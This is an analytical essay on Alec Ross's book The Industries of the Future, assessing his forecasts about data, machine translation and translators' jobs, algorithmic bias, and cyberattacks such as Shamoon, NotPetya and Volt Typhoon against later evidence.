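# Alec Ross on data as a raw material and code as a weapon

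## Alec Ross and the two chapters of his 2016 book

Alec Ross is an American writer, teacher and former government adviser who focuses on how new technology affects economies and states. His best-known book, *The Industries of the Future*, came out in February 2016 and surveys the businesses he expected to shape the coming decades. Two of its six chapters are about power as much as business. One covers computer code as a weapon, and the other covers data as an economic resource.

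Ross comes from Charleston, West Virginia. His Greek publisher, Ikaros, gives his birth year as 1971 on its page *Alec Ross*. In *The Industries of the Future*, Ross (2016) recalls that he spent eight years helping to run a technology-based social venture he had co-founded. In 2008 he convened the group that advised Barack Obama's presidential campaign on technology and media policy. Obama beat Hillary Clinton in the primaries, but when she became Secretary of State she created a post for Ross, senior adviser for innovation, which he held from 2009 to 2013 (Kirkus Reviews, 2015). His job was to modernise diplomacy and to connect American technology companies with American foreign policy. By his own count, it lasted 1,435 days and took him more than half a million miles.

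Since then he has mostly taught and written. He held fellowships at Columbia and Johns Hopkins, and he now teaches at Bologna Business School, where his courses cover how geopolitics affects company strategy. Bologna Business School's *Geopolitics and business* (2025) reports that he opened a new course on geoeconomics there in February 2025. He also invests, and according to Bologna Business School's *Alec Ross*, he is a board partner at the venture-capital firm Amplo and a director or adviser of several companies, some of them in cybersecurity. These posts are relevant to his forecast of a boom in cybersecurity, but the school gives no dates for them, so they are weak evidence about his interests in 2016.

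Ross has since written two more books. In *The Raging 2020s* (2021), he argues that the balance between governments, citizens and companies has broken down. The Publishers Weekly review singles out his attack on "shareholder capitalism", the practice of putting shareholders' profits above every other goal. *The Italian Dream* (2026) is about Italy. In *Il sogno italiano deve ripartire con metodo*, an interview with Bertini (2026), Ross blamed the country's stagnation on a cultivated self-pity that makes problems seem inevitable.

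### The plan of the book

Ross opens with a job he had in the summer of 1991, mopping the floor of a Charleston concert hall after midnight. He was a student, but for the older men on the crew the job was one of the few options left, because machines had replaced the miners and the factories had moved to Mexico or India. He generalises from their experience, arguing that the last wave of innovation and globalisation lifted more than a billion people in poor countries into the middle class but harmed workers in rich ones, and that the next wave will threaten middle classes everywhere.

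The six chapters come in pairs. Chapters 1 and 2 cover robots and genetics. Chapter 3, on digital money, goes with chapter 4, "The Weaponization of Code", because both describe computer code moving into areas that governments used to control. Chapter 5, "Data: The Raw Material of the Information Age", goes with chapter 6, on which countries will prosper. So Ross does not present the code and data chapters as a unit, though they are adjacent and together fill 65 pages, about a quarter of the text.

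Ross and his publisher give different time frames for his forecasts. In the introduction to *The Industries of the Future*, Ross promises to cover the industries that will drive "the next 20 years" of change, while Simon & Schuster describes the book as covering the next ten. The ten-year period ended in February 2026, but the 20-year period has almost a decade left. Several of his forecasts include specific dates, which makes them the fairest to check.

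### Money and force

A single claim in the introduction links chapters 3 and 4. Ross writes that code will transform two spheres that are "traditionally state monopolies: money and force."

Governments have a fairly literal monopoly on money, since they issue the currency and stand behind it. Ross's main example of a challenge to that monopoly is Bitcoin, a digital currency with no central bank. Its users share a public record of every payment, and the computers in the network must solve a laborious puzzle, which takes about ten minutes on average, before they can add a new batch of payments to the record. That delay gives the network time to catch anyone who tries to spend the same coin twice, without an official having to vouch for the transaction. Ross sees a milder version of the same shift in online marketplaces such as eBay and Airbnb, where buyers rely more on other users' ratings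 than on consumer protection by the state.

States have had the sole lawful claim to use force and, usually, the means to overpower anyone who disputes that claim. They have never had a literal monopoly on force, because robbers and rebels have always used violence without permission. Code affects the means but not the legal claim, because on Ross's account a small group with some skill can now do the kind of remote harm that once required an army or an intelligence service.

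He does not expect the state to disappear in either sphere. In *Industries of the Future by Alec Ross Book Notes & Quotes*, a reader's page-numbered selection of passages, he predicts that most of today's digital currencies will vanish but that digital currency as a category will survive, and he thinks Bitcoin has more promise as a method for making trusted transactions than as a currency. On force, he writes that most countries are developing cyberdefence strategies, but that a rogue group or even one person could build damaging cyberweapons with a little time and effort. His claim is best read as saying that states will stay strong but lose their exclusive control in both spheres.

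### The terms he uses

Big data means very large data sets together with the computing that finds patterns in them quickly enough to act on. The computing matters more than the size, because, as Ross warns in chapter 5, a growing pile of data is useless to anyone who cannot process it. Speed matters too, as one of his examples shows. A bank that checks a shopkeeper's credit score is looking at the past, while a lender with live access to the shop's books sees each dollar come in and go out and can decide on a loan from the state of the business that day.

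Algorithms find the patterns. An algorithm is a fixed series of steps that turns an input into a result, and a computer can carry it out without a person deciding anything along the way. Ross gives the stock market as an example. By his figures, about seven billion shares changed hands in the United States each day, and preprogrammed algorithms made two-thirds of the trades.

Ross uses the term "weaponization of code" to mean the use of computer code to steal, disrupt or destroy as an act of conflict or crime. The usual tool is malware, which is software written to enter, spy on or damage a computer system without its owner's consent.

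The Internet of Things consists of everyday and industrial objects, including cars, tractors, watches, kitchen appliances and even clothes, that send and receive data over a network. Ross attributes its growth to a steep fall in the cost of sensors and data storage. Speaking in March 2016, in Carnegie Council's *The Industries of the Future* (2016), he put the number of connected devices at 16 billion and expected 40 billion within four years. These objects connect his two chapters more firmly than anything in his introduction. A networked home records when its occupants come and go, which is valuable to a company that wants to sell them something. A burglar who breaks into the network gets the same record and may be able to switch off the alarm.

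A norm is a shared expectation about behaviour, and it may be entirely voluntary. A treaty binds the states that join it. During the Cold War, for example, the nuclear powers negotiated treaties to limit the spread of their weapons. Ross uses the word "norm" in two senses that are easy to confuse. In the data chapter he means the attitudes of ordinary people, for instance about what counts as a scandal, which can change without anybody deciding to change them. In the code chapter he means what governments expect of one another, and somebody usually has to propose such a norm and others have to go along with it.

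### What kind of evidence he offers

Ross is a reporter and a former official, and he argues from what he has seen and the people he has met. His publisher says he visited forty-one countries during his time at the State Department. At the Mugunga refugee camp in the Congo, for example, 72,000 people lived in shacks of plastic sheeting and corrugated iron, and he found mobile phones everywhere. People without bank accounts were using them to send, receive and store money. One visit like this can show that a technology works in very hard conditions, but not how widespread the practice is, and Ross, to his credit, adds a national figure, a mobile penetration rate of 44 percent.

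His interviews have a different strength, which is his access to people whose opinions influence investment, including, according to the blurb on Hoopla, the founders of Google and Twitter. At the Carnegie Council he described three conversations about Bitcoin and its shared record with Lloyd Blankfein, then head of the bank Goldman Sachs. In the first, Blankfein associated Bitcoin with people buying drugs. By the third, the bank was studying the technology, and in December 2015, Ross said, it filed a patent application for its own digital currency. This is decent evidence that a sceptical institution changed its mind, and outsiders can look up the patent filing. It is much poorer evidence for the prediction Ross then made, that the technology would cut the fee on a $10,000 international transfer from $300 to three cents. People who build or finance a technology know a lot about it but also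 have reasons to promote it, and Ross's old job was to bring such people into contact with the government.

Ross has first-hand knowledge from his years in office that few writers on technology have. He recalled, for example, that before NATO's 2011 campaign in Libya American officials considered disabling the air defences around Tripoli with a cyberattack, which would have spared lives, but concluded that they could not do it in time. Outsiders can check little of this, and such knowledge becomes outdated. Ross conceded the latter point in the same talk. He had been out of government for three years and no longer read intelligence reports, so he declined to judge whether cyberattacks or terrorism posed the more imminent threat.

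The market forecasts may be the weakest evidence in the book, although they look the most solid. Kirkus Reviews cites the book's figure of $78 billion for the cybersecurity market and a projection of $120 billion by 2017. Ross expected even faster growth, to $175 billion by the end of 2017. A market forecast is a guess about what customers will spend. Spending can rise because attacks are getting worse, because customers are frightened, or because sellers are good at frightening them, and the total doesn't show which. Ross recognizes this problem and warns that security firms could profit from the public's technical ignorance much as hackers do.

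The two chapters are therefore better evidence that something is possible, or that important people believe in it, than of how often it happens or what caused it. This doesn't make them unreliable, but claims about who will hold power over a whole era need evidence about frequency and cause.

### Reception

The book became a *New York Times* bestseller and has appeared in twenty-four languages. Early trade reviews were warm. Kirkus Reviews praised its "discerning insights", and the Publishers Weekly review, *The Industries of the Future* (2015), called it "astute and enlightening". Both reviews briefly summarize the book and give a verdict without testing its arguments. The New York Journal of Books review, also titled *The Industries of the Future*, was just as enthusiastic but noted that Ross worries about hacking, cyber conflict and the loss of privacy. In *Tomorrow's World*, a review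 for the *Literary Review*, Paul-Choudhury liked the West Virginia opening and remarked that the future is a moving target, especially for anyone writing about it in a printed book.

Gary Anderson, reviewing the book for The Washington Times (2016), recommended it but called the chapter on military matters its weakest part and said Ross was "out of area" there. Anderson is a retired Marine colonel who had directed a Marine Corps centre on emerging threats, which gives his opinion some weight. But he gives no example of a mistake, so readers can't tell what prompted the criticism.

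The most hostile review came from the left. In *Forget Techno-Optimism*, written for *In These Times* before the 2016 election, Lehmann read the book as a policy manual for a future Clinton presidency and accused Ross of trusting markets to look after the public. He also complained that Ross proposes no specific policies to protect workers in the "sharing economy" of firms like Uber. Lehmann observed that Ross devotes many pages to financial technology but never mentions the part that Wall Street's mathematical analysts played in the housing bubble before the crash of 2008. This omission bears directly on the data chapter, because those analysts had plenty of data and misinterpreted it.

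Lehmann goes too far, though, when he says Ross believes innovation can never make anything worse. Ross says in his introduction that the coming wave could return many people to poverty, and in chapter 5 he warns that big data can reproduce discrimination against minorities. He told the Carnegie Council audience that the book is "neither utopian nor dystopian" and on balance optimistic, which seems about right.

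### The two theses

Ross argues in chapter 5 that data is the raw material of the information age, as land was of the agricultural age and iron of the industrial age, and that whoever owns and controls data and can draw meaning from it will hold economic and political power. In chapter 4, he argues that the weaponization of code is the most important development in warfare since nuclear weapons, and that it has opened a domain of conflict without widely held norms or rules.

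## Data as a raw material: who gains wealth and power from it

Ross bases his thesis about data on a comparison with earlier economies. He told the Carnegie Council that landowners had economic and political power in the agricultural age, and that in the industrial age this power went to whoever owned the factories and controlled access to natural resources. He sees the owners of data as the next group to hold it.

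Ross argues that every age has an input on which most production depends, and that today's is data. In his view, whoever controls that input decides who else may use it and on what terms, which brings wealth and then political influence. The ownership of data is therefore a central political question, and Ross writes in the book that it is as important as the ownership of land and factories used to be.

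The industrial example doesn't quite fit, because Ross names iron as the raw material of that age but says factory owners held the power. Iron ore made few people powerful unless someone could smelt it, shape it and sell the result. If data resembles iron, power will probably go to those who own the computers and software that turn records into decisions, as factories turned iron into goods.

Ross comes close to saying this himself, since he says power goes only to those who can also draw meaning from their data. In passages collected in *Industries of the Future by Alec Ross Book Notes & Quotes*, he describes a loop in which large data sets justify spending on powerful computers, which then make it easier to gather larger data sets. One of his examples is Palantir, an American company whose software turns its customers' messy records into maps and charts. Its only customer from 2005 to 2008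 was the CIA. Palantir draws meaning from data that other organisations hold, so one party can own data while another makes sense of it, and Ross's formula doesn't settle which of them ends up with the power.

He is also undecided about where the gains will go. Online marketplaces let even the smallest seller trade with anyone, but the sales go through a few platforms, usually based in California or China. The book compares Silicon Valley to ancient Rome, collecting tribute from its provinces. In chapter 6, though, Ross asks whether big data will pull other industries towards Silicon Valley or become a tool that any business can use wherever it is, and he presents arguments for both. The claim that data brings power to a few owners holds only if the first outcome occurs.

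### How much data there is

To illustrate the importance of data, Ross said in remarks quoted in the IMF's *Have Data—Will Travel* (2017) that 90 percent of the world's data had appeared in the previous two years, and that people now produced as much data every two days as in all of history up to 2003.

The claim that 90 percent of all data is less than two years old was already dated, since SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, published it in 2013. If it is true, the total has grown tenfold in two years, so for it to stay true from 2013 to 2017, the total would have had to grow a hundredfold. The claim also contradicts Ross's next statement in the book, that digital data grows by 50 percent a year. At that rate the total multiplies by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 in two years, and the new part makes up 1 − 1/2.25, or about 56 percent. To reach 90 percent, the total would have to more than triple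 every year.

The second number goes back to Eric Schmidt, then the head of Google, who told a conference in August 2010 that humanity had created five exabytes (five billion gigabytes) of information up to 2003. Peter Lyman and Hal Varian at Berkeley had estimated the same amount, but only for new information stored in 2002. Schmidt seems to have mistaken their one-year figure for the total up to 2003.

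Ross's cases support his argument better than the rapid growth of data does, because by his own reasoning the volume of data matters less than what people can do with it.

### Farms and banks

Precision agriculture means measuring conditions across a field and treating each part differently, so that seed, water and fertiliser go only where they will help. Ross calls it the best hope for feeding a larger population. He noticed that the costly software sits on remote servers and that farmers use it through cheap tablets and phones. He expects the biggest effect in poorer countries once the equipment gets cheaper.

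This is a good argument that data can raise harvests but a weaker one about power. A detailed record of a field is worth little to anyone without access to the field, so the landowner still has considerable bargaining power. That could change if farmers came to depend on one supplier's software and couldn't take their records to a competitor. Ross partly recognizes this danger, remarking that Silicon Valley's leading firms don't remain passive when an industry such as precision agriculture succeeds elsewhere.

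Ross begins his discussion of banking with the idea that a bank is a giant ledger of who has money and who owes it. Banks store value, move it and price risk, which are all jobs for a data company, and the book includes the claim that Google could do them better than most banks. Ross asks an interviewee named Zac why Google hasn't opened a bank, and Zac answers that the obstacles are mainly regulatory. Regulators want a bank to be a very safe place to keep other people's money, and they distrust newcomers with unfamiliar business models.

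That answer complicates the thesis. A company can have the data and the computers and still lack the power, because the state decides who may enter the business. Ross also overstates what data gives a lender. He writes that live access to a shop's books reveals the merchant's "true value", but the books can't show that a rival is about to open next door, and they omit any sale the shopkeeper doesn't record.

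### The translation forecast

Ross's riskiest prediction was about translation, because he set a date for it. In *The Language Barrier Is About to Fall*, a January 2016 essay for the *Wall Street Journal*, he predicted that within ten years a small earpiece would whisper a translation almost as the other person spoke, with a delay of "the speed of sound". The voice would sound like the speaker's own, unlike Apple's Siri, and eight dinner guests could speak eight languages while each heard only one. In the book he added that the only professional translators left in ten years would be those who worked on the software.

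Ross gave the same reason for both forecasts. Translation tools were already handling more than a billion translations a day, and users supplied more data each time they flagged a mistake. Further improvement was a matter of "more data, more computing power and better software." Professional translators said that dialect, inflection and nuance were too complex for computers, and Ross flatly said they were wrong. He was more careful when speaking to a reporter for The Independent's *Language barriers may be consigned to history by earpiece gadget*, saying he couldn't imagine a time when people stopped valuing other languages, because real communication includes nuances that come only from speaking directly.

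Some readers agreed with Ross, including an Electronic Design columnist in *Machine translators poised to climb Tower of Babel* (2016). Others objected at once. In *A perfect Babelfish in 2026?* (2016), a language blogger pointed out that people had been making this prediction for half a century, that speech recognition struggled with noise, and that Google Translate produced poor results eight times out of ten. His main objection was that the software only looked for the statistically likeliest match, without understanding grammar or the world, so he expected little improvement "barring a scientific breakthrough". A language professor writing for The Conversation went further, arguing that computers could never learn to interpret some nuances, such as sarcasm, metaphor or the choice between the formal and informal "you" in Spanish.

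The breakthrough came in late 2016, when Google began to replace phrase-matching with neural networks, which learn to represent a whole sentence and its context. The new systems still learned from statistics, and nobody had to write grammar rules into them. The blogger was right about the software of early 2016 but wrong that statistical learning had reached its limit. Ross was right about the direction, although "better software" involved a change of method that more data alone would not have produced.

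By 2026 anyone could buy something close to the earpiece. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, published in June, announced a system that works with any headphones, recognises more than 70 languages and keeps the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch. In video meetings it handles over 2,000 language pairs in one call, much like an online version of Ross's dinner party, though at first only selected business customers could try this feature.

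The clearest miss is the delay, since Google's system runs a few seconds behind the speaker. Jennings (2026), in *Timekettle LiveTalk AI Translation Earbuds review*, called a rival product's translations excellent but measured an audio lag of about seven seconds. Sound crosses a dinner table in a few thousandths of a second. Faster computers will narrow this gap but can't close it, because languages put words in different orders. A German speaker may leave the verb until the end of a clause, so an interpreter who needs it earlier in the English sentence has to wait or guess. Google describes the same trade-off between waiting for context and keeping up.

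Quality varies. In July 2026, Habib tested the feature on AirPods with four bilingual speakers for the consumer group Which? (*We tested Apple’s Live Translation feature*). The translations were generally accurate, but the voice was Siri's, the feature covered only nine languages, and British Airways came out as "Briti shareway". Habib was also distracted by hearing the speaker and the translation at once. Jewiss (2026), in *I Tested AirPods' Live Translation In Japan*, found that the same feature worked in real situations without embarrassing mistakes, while Egbon (2026), in *How do translation earbuds actually work?*, called the technology far from mature. On balance, the earpiece Ross predicted exists, though it is slower and less polished than he promised, and he deserves credit for a forecast that experts dismissed.

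Ross was most wrong about who would benefit. In his essay, he looked forward to trade with the islands of Indonesia, which has some 700 languages, and with Papua New Guinea, which has 850. A service with 70 languages covers few of them. Systems that learn from recorded language work best in the languages with the most recorded material, so the places Ross hoped to bring into the world economy benefit last.

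### What happened to the translators

The forecast about jobs failed. The United States had 68,200 interpreters and translators in 2016, and Slator, a news site for the language industry, reported that officials expected 80,300 by 2026. Slator later reported an official count of about 78,300 for 2023. The count then fell to 75,300 in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends*, and to 73,900 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*. The 2025 count is 8 percent higher than in 2016, when Ross wrote, but nearly 6 percent lower than in 2023. The Bureau expects slight growth to 2035.

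These totals combine translators, who work with text, and interpreters, who work with speech or sign language, so a rise among interpreters could offset a fall among translators. They also don't measure how many jobs would exist without machine translation. *Translation in the Age of AI* (Manning, 2026) cites an estimate by the Oxford economist Carl Frey that there would have been around 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023 without it. If Frey is right, machine translation mostly limited hiring rather than eliminating the profession.

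Translators' work has changed more than their number. 樊 (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, reported figures that Peng Tianyang, who heads a graduate school of translation in Beijing, presented in June. In China, technology alone now handles almost 30 percent of companies' translation tasks, and a person corrects a machine's draft in about 40 percent more. About 99 percent of professional translators work with such tools. Yet China has about 6.87 million people in the field, and the number is still growing by 0.9 percent a year. Most translators use the software but don't work on developing it, as Ross said they would.

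Workers who keep their jobs may still lose pay or face worse conditions. *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline*, in The Brussels Times, reports a survey of 114 members of a Belgian translators' association. One in three of those whose turnover fell in 2024 blamed AI, or about one in eight of everyone surveyed. In *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* (Thompson, 2026), interpreters at LanguageLine Solutions describe heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout.

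The output of China's translation industry fell in 2025, but Peng warned against reading too much into this, because the statistics leave out technology companies that sell AI translation. Some of the money may have moved to them. Many of those companies' systems were trained on translations that people had made and published, and Peng said the law had yet to settle how far developers may use such work. This is the best support for Ross's thesis in any of his cases, because the people who supplied the data are not the ones who profit from processing it.

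### Whether data resembles land or iron

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti point out in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020) that any number of companies can use the same data at once without using it up, unlike physical inputs such as farmland. Society therefore gains when many firms share data, but firms that own data may hoard it for fear that rivals will use it to overtake them. In their model, giving consumers ownership works better because consumers can sell the same data to many firms while still weighing their own privacy.

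This weakens the analogy with land but not Ross's conclusion. A company can keep others out of its servers even though it would still have its data after sharing it, and that exclusion gives it power. Because data can be copied and land cannot, a government could order a company to share a database without taking it away. Who owns data is therefore, if anything, more open to political decision than who owned land.

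*"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* (2013), a collection edited by the media historian Lisa Gitelman, disputes the word "raw". It argues that data never exists in a natural state, because somebody has to decide what to record and how to classify it. Ross partly agrees, writing that data takes on "values and prejudices" when people structure it. But bias can enter earlier, when people decide what to collect. For example, a lender's model can't correct for cash sales that were never recorded, however carefully its engineers handle the rest of the data.

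The strongest objection is that computing power may be scarcer than data. When production needs two things, the owner of the scarcer one can usually charge more. Companies can copy enormous amounts of text from the internet, but they have to wait for advanced chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, increased its annual revenue from about $27 billion to about $130 billion between its 2023 and 2025 financial years without owning much of the data its customers process.

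Data owners have also begun to get paid. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But the judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the authors won compensation for the piracy but no general right to charge for training. Compared with what chipmakers earn, data owners' bargaining power still looks modest. Ross's formula holds up best if the emphasis is on its last part, the ability to draw meaning from data.

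### His warnings about algorithms

Ross writes that larger data sets contain more correlations, "both spurious and legitimate", and that most programs are bad at telling them apart, so people with more data won't necessarily understand more. A thousand unrelated measurements form 499,500 pairs, and a test that wrongly accepts one pair in twenty will produce about 25,000 false correlations.

Ross warned that big data, which often relies on historical records, can reproduce discrimination, and events soon proved him right. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had scrapped an experimental recruiting tool that learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men, and marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Ross's hiring example raises a separate problem. He imagines software that compares health indicators with fitness for work and rejects an applicant who is healthy now but likely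 to fall ill. Better data could in principle fix Amazon's problem, but it would make the one in Ross's example worse, because it is unfair to use the prediction at all.

Ross's remedy is human judgement, and he cites Slaby, a builder of big data tools who thinks they work best under human control. Human judgement helps with spurious correlations, since an expert can spot a connection that makes no sense, but it helps much less with inherited bias, because reviewers may share the habits that produced the records.

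Ross expects algorithms to influence people as well as judge them. He predicts "digital nudges", small prompts that use personal data and behavioural science to steer people's choices throughout the day. He fears that love, spontaneity and autonomy may suffer. This is the hardest of his warnings to test, because he gives no date and no way to measure the damage.

Ross saw that software able to recreate a speaker's voice in another language could also be used to impersonate that speaker in dozens of languages. In 2019 the insurer of a British energy firm said that criminals had used such software to imitate the voice of the parent company's chief executive and obtain €220,000. Google now puts an inaudible watermark in the audio its translation model produces. This helps identify Google's output, but criminals can use other programs.

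### What would stay human

Ross saw nothing in big data that would change an old division of labour. Machines would still be good at working long hours and doing difficult calculations, and people at creativity and "understanding social and cultural context".

The claim about creativity has not lasted. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had worked out, without being given the answer, how to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method mathematicians had derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work.

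Ross's claim that social context would remain a human strength contradicts his forecast that computers would learn to handle nuance in translation. A translator has to understand a social situation to choose between the formal and informal "you" or to recognise a joke, so a computer that handled nuance would also have to handle social context. The evidence from 2026 falls between the two positions, with machines handling enough context for a holiday conversation but not for a published book. Habib could follow the gist of what the Spanish speaker said through the AirPods, but the tone was wrong. Peng, who trains translators and so has an interest in the answer, said that no reputable publisher would print a machine's translation without human work on it.

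## Computer code as a weapon

The networks that collect data also give attackers a way in. Ross calls the weaponization of code "the most significant development in warfare since the weaponization of fissile material" on page 124 of the book, according to *Industries of the Future by Alec Ross Book Notes & Quotes*. Fissile material is the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb. Ross repeated the comparison at the Italian Embassy in Washington, as FedTech's *'Weaponization of Code' Represents Revolution in Cyberwarfare* (2016) reported, and in essays in 2019 and 2021.

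### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Ross's main premise is that the barrier to entry, meaning the skill, money and materials needed to build a weapon, is lower for cyberweapons than for nuclear arms. In *Will the next war be a cyberwar?*, Ross (2019) wrote that nuclear arms take years of work, billions of dollars, and rare scientists and materials, while a cyberweapon takes a computer, an internet connection and the right coding skills.

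Ross has three further premises. The first is that other people can reuse a cyberweapon. At the Carnegie Council, he pointed out that nobody can put a grenade back together after it explodes, whereas the victim of a cyberattack may keep the code and use it against someone else. Weak states could therefore use weapons that only strong ones could have written. Second, he expects the number of targets to grow as people connect more objects to networks. His third premise is that an attack on a network has no clear link to territory. A company may have its headquarters in one country and its servers in another, and it isn't obvious which government should respond if someone attacks the servers.

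These premises support the claim that cyberweapons will be common and hard to control, but not the claim that code matters more than every other military development since 1945. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed well over 100,000 people, and no cyberattack has killed nearly as many. Cheap drones have a low barrier to entry too, and they have killed far more people in Ukraine than cyberattacks have.

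Nuclear weapons are also only one comparison. The Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (2017) covers fourteen comparisons, including Pearl Harbor and privateers, private ships that governments licensed to attack their enemies. Privateers may suit Ross's argument better than nuclear weapons do, because he worries so much about private groups and companies fighting alongside or against states.

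### Three types of attack

Ross sorts attacks by which property of a network they damage. An attack on confidentiality steals or releases secret information. His example is a campaign traced to China that hit more than 30 American firms while he was in government. Google, the most famous victim, publicly accused the Chinese government of trying to steal its most valuable algorithms.

An attack on availability floods a website or network with so many requests that legitimate users can't get through. Iran began a series of these against American banks in August 2012. The internal National Security Agency (NSA) memo *Iran Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ* described them as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme.

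An integrity attack alters or destroys code or data, often to damage equipment or infrastructure. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Attackers can also combine types of attack, for instance by stealing files before erasing them.

In Iberdrola's *The Cyber Conflicts that will define the next five years* (2021), Ross predicted that integrity attacks would define cyber conflict until 2026. He included attacks by criminal gangs that threaten to destroy a company's data unless it pays a ransom. He was right that the gangs would become a matter of national security. Max Smeets, who studies cyber conflict at ETH Zurich, said in Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons* that the ransomware gang Conti ran the only cyber campaign to make a state declare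 an emergency. Costa Rica declared that emergency in 2022. But theft remained just as important. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had entered the networks of several large telephone companies, apparently to spy on their customers.

### The attack on Saudi Aramco

Ross opens his chapter with the attack on Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. On 15 August 2012, malware that researchers named Shamoon began erasing files on Aramco's office computers. Most of the staff were at home for one of the holiest nights of Ramadan. That October, Nicole Perlroth reported in the *New York Times* that the malware had destroyed data on three-quarters of the company's office PCs and replaced it with a picture of a burning American flag.

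In a message quoted in eWeek's *Researchers Say Shamoon Possibly Linked to Attack on Saudi Oil Company*, the attackers claimed to have hit 30,000 computers. Smeets puts the number at 20,000. Aramco cut off outside access to its systems as a precaution and, according to CCDCOE's *Shamoon (2012)*, had restored its main internal services by the end of the month. The attack was expensive and humiliating, but oil kept flowing throughout because the company ran its wells and pipelines on separate networks.

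Ross attributes the attack to a group linked to the Iranian government. *Typhoon-like data wiper is latest computer virus headache* (2012) reported that an "Arab Youth Group" had claimed responsibility. A group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice also claimed it. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, suspected amateurs, partly because the code contained basic mistakes. But the NSA blamed Iran in a memo of April 2013, which Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept (2015) published. These views are compatible, since a government can employ or encourage clumsy programmers. If Iran did so here, the attack is fairly good evidence for Ross's claim that the barrier to entry is low, because amateurish code wrecked tens of thousands of machines.

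Ross also uses Aramco to support his premise about reuse. At the Carnegie Council he said there was evidence that the malware had a digital signature much like that of the code allegedly used against Iran's nuclear facilities. He was careful to call this an allegation, but he then relied on it to suggest that Iran had obtained the code and used it against the Saudis.

The technical evidence doesn't support him. In Securelist's *Shamoon the Wiper*, Kaspersky's researchers compared Shamoon with Wiper, malware that had erased Iranian computers in April 2012. The two used different file names and erased disks in different patterns, so the researchers concluded that Shamoon was probably a copycat. They never recovered Wiper itself, so they could compare Shamoon only with the traces Wiper had left on damaged disks. The NSA likewise wrote that Iran, whose own oil industry had suffered a similar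 attack, had shown a "clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others." Neither Kaspersky nor the NSA linked Shamoon to Stuxnet, the code Ross seems to have had in mind.

This evidence suggests that the attackers imitated a method rather than reusing code. An imitator still has to find programmers, so the case is weaker evidence than Ross suggests that the barrier to making such weapons has fallen. Ross was right that attackers can reuse code, but better examples came in 2017, when WannaCry, malware from North Korea, and NotPetya, malware from Russia, both spread with the help of tools leaked from American intelligence.

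### Two routes to war

In his 2019 essay, Ross describes two ways a cyberattack could start a war. In one, the company that was attacked strikes back. He asks what would have happened if Google's engineers had responded to the Chinese attack by disabling the attackers' network. China might have treated this as an act of war by an American company, and the United States would probably have felt obliged to get involved.

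Google took a step towards retaliating. In January 2010 the *New York Times* reported that Google's engineers had gained access to a computer in Taiwan that they suspected was a source of the attack. They looked for evidence and, as far as anyone knows, damaged nothing. No military crisis followed. American law forbids companies to break into other people's computers, even in self-defence, which gives them a strong reason to leave retaliation to the state. Ross's other example, North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, ended with official denunciations and a brief internet outage in North Korea. He admits that this conflict stayed contained.

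The other route is an attack through the Internet of Things. Ross argues that people would react to an attack on a power grid or transport system as they would to a bomb, because it would harm citizens directly. He imagines a terrorist or hostile state shocking all the pacemakers in a country at once. Voters whose grandfathers had died would demand more than a cyberattack in response.

Fortune (2017) reported that St Jude Medical had fixed a flaw that could have let hackers into its pacemaker monitors, after a bitter dispute with the researchers who exposed it. But nobody is known to have attacked a patient this way, and pacemakers come from several manufacturers, so one flaw would be unlikely to affect them all. Hackers have, however, attacked power grids. They cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015, 2016 and 2022, and none of these blackouts set off a new war or drew a military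 response from Ukraine's allies. Russia and Ukraine were already fighting, though, so these cases can't show how a country at peace would react, especially if people died.

### Who has a reason to break things

When an audience member asked whether the American grid was easy to hack, Ross said no. He thought some states could do it but lacked a reason. If New York went dark and share prices fell by three or four percent, China would lose money, because it owns American shares and depends on the American economy. The Chinese, he writes in the book, "have incentives to steal but not to break." He considered Russia by far the greater danger because, after the sanctions over Ukraine, it no longer felt it had much stake in Western markets.

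Russia's record fits Ross's view of code as a weapon well. In December 2015, weeks before Ross's book came out, hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine for up to six hours. A year later they blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Western governments attribute these attacks to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence. In June 2017 the same unit released NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but gave its victims no way to recover their data. It spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

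NotPetya also damaged Russian companies. Ross assumes that governments know who will suffer from an attack and decide accordingly. But a state can also carelessly damage things it has no reason to damage, and Smeets isn't sure that Sandworm expected the consequences of NotPetya.

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that Microsoft named in May 2023, fits Ross's account less easily. In February 2024 American security agencies reported that it had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had stayed in some of them for at least five years. The agencies saw little there worth stealing and judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war.

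China has therefore prepared to break things, though no one has shown that Volt Typhoon has cut off any of these services. In peacetime, this is consistent with Ross's argument. But in a war over Taiwan, China would already be losing its trade and investments, so it would have little reason left for restraint. Ross saw some of this danger and warned that companies had not considered what would happen if China began to behave like Russia. His argument works better as an account of how trade restrains a government than as a judgement about two particular countries.

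### Two forecasts that came out too high

Ross forecast that the number of connected devices, including phones and computers, would grow from 16 billion in 2016 to 40 billion by 2020. IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* counted 21.7 billion, so the increase was less than a quarter of what he predicted. IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025) projected that the Internet of Things alone, without phones and computers, would reach 21.1 billion devices by the end of 2025 and 39 billion in 2030. Ross's total is likely to be reached before 2030, but most of a decade late.

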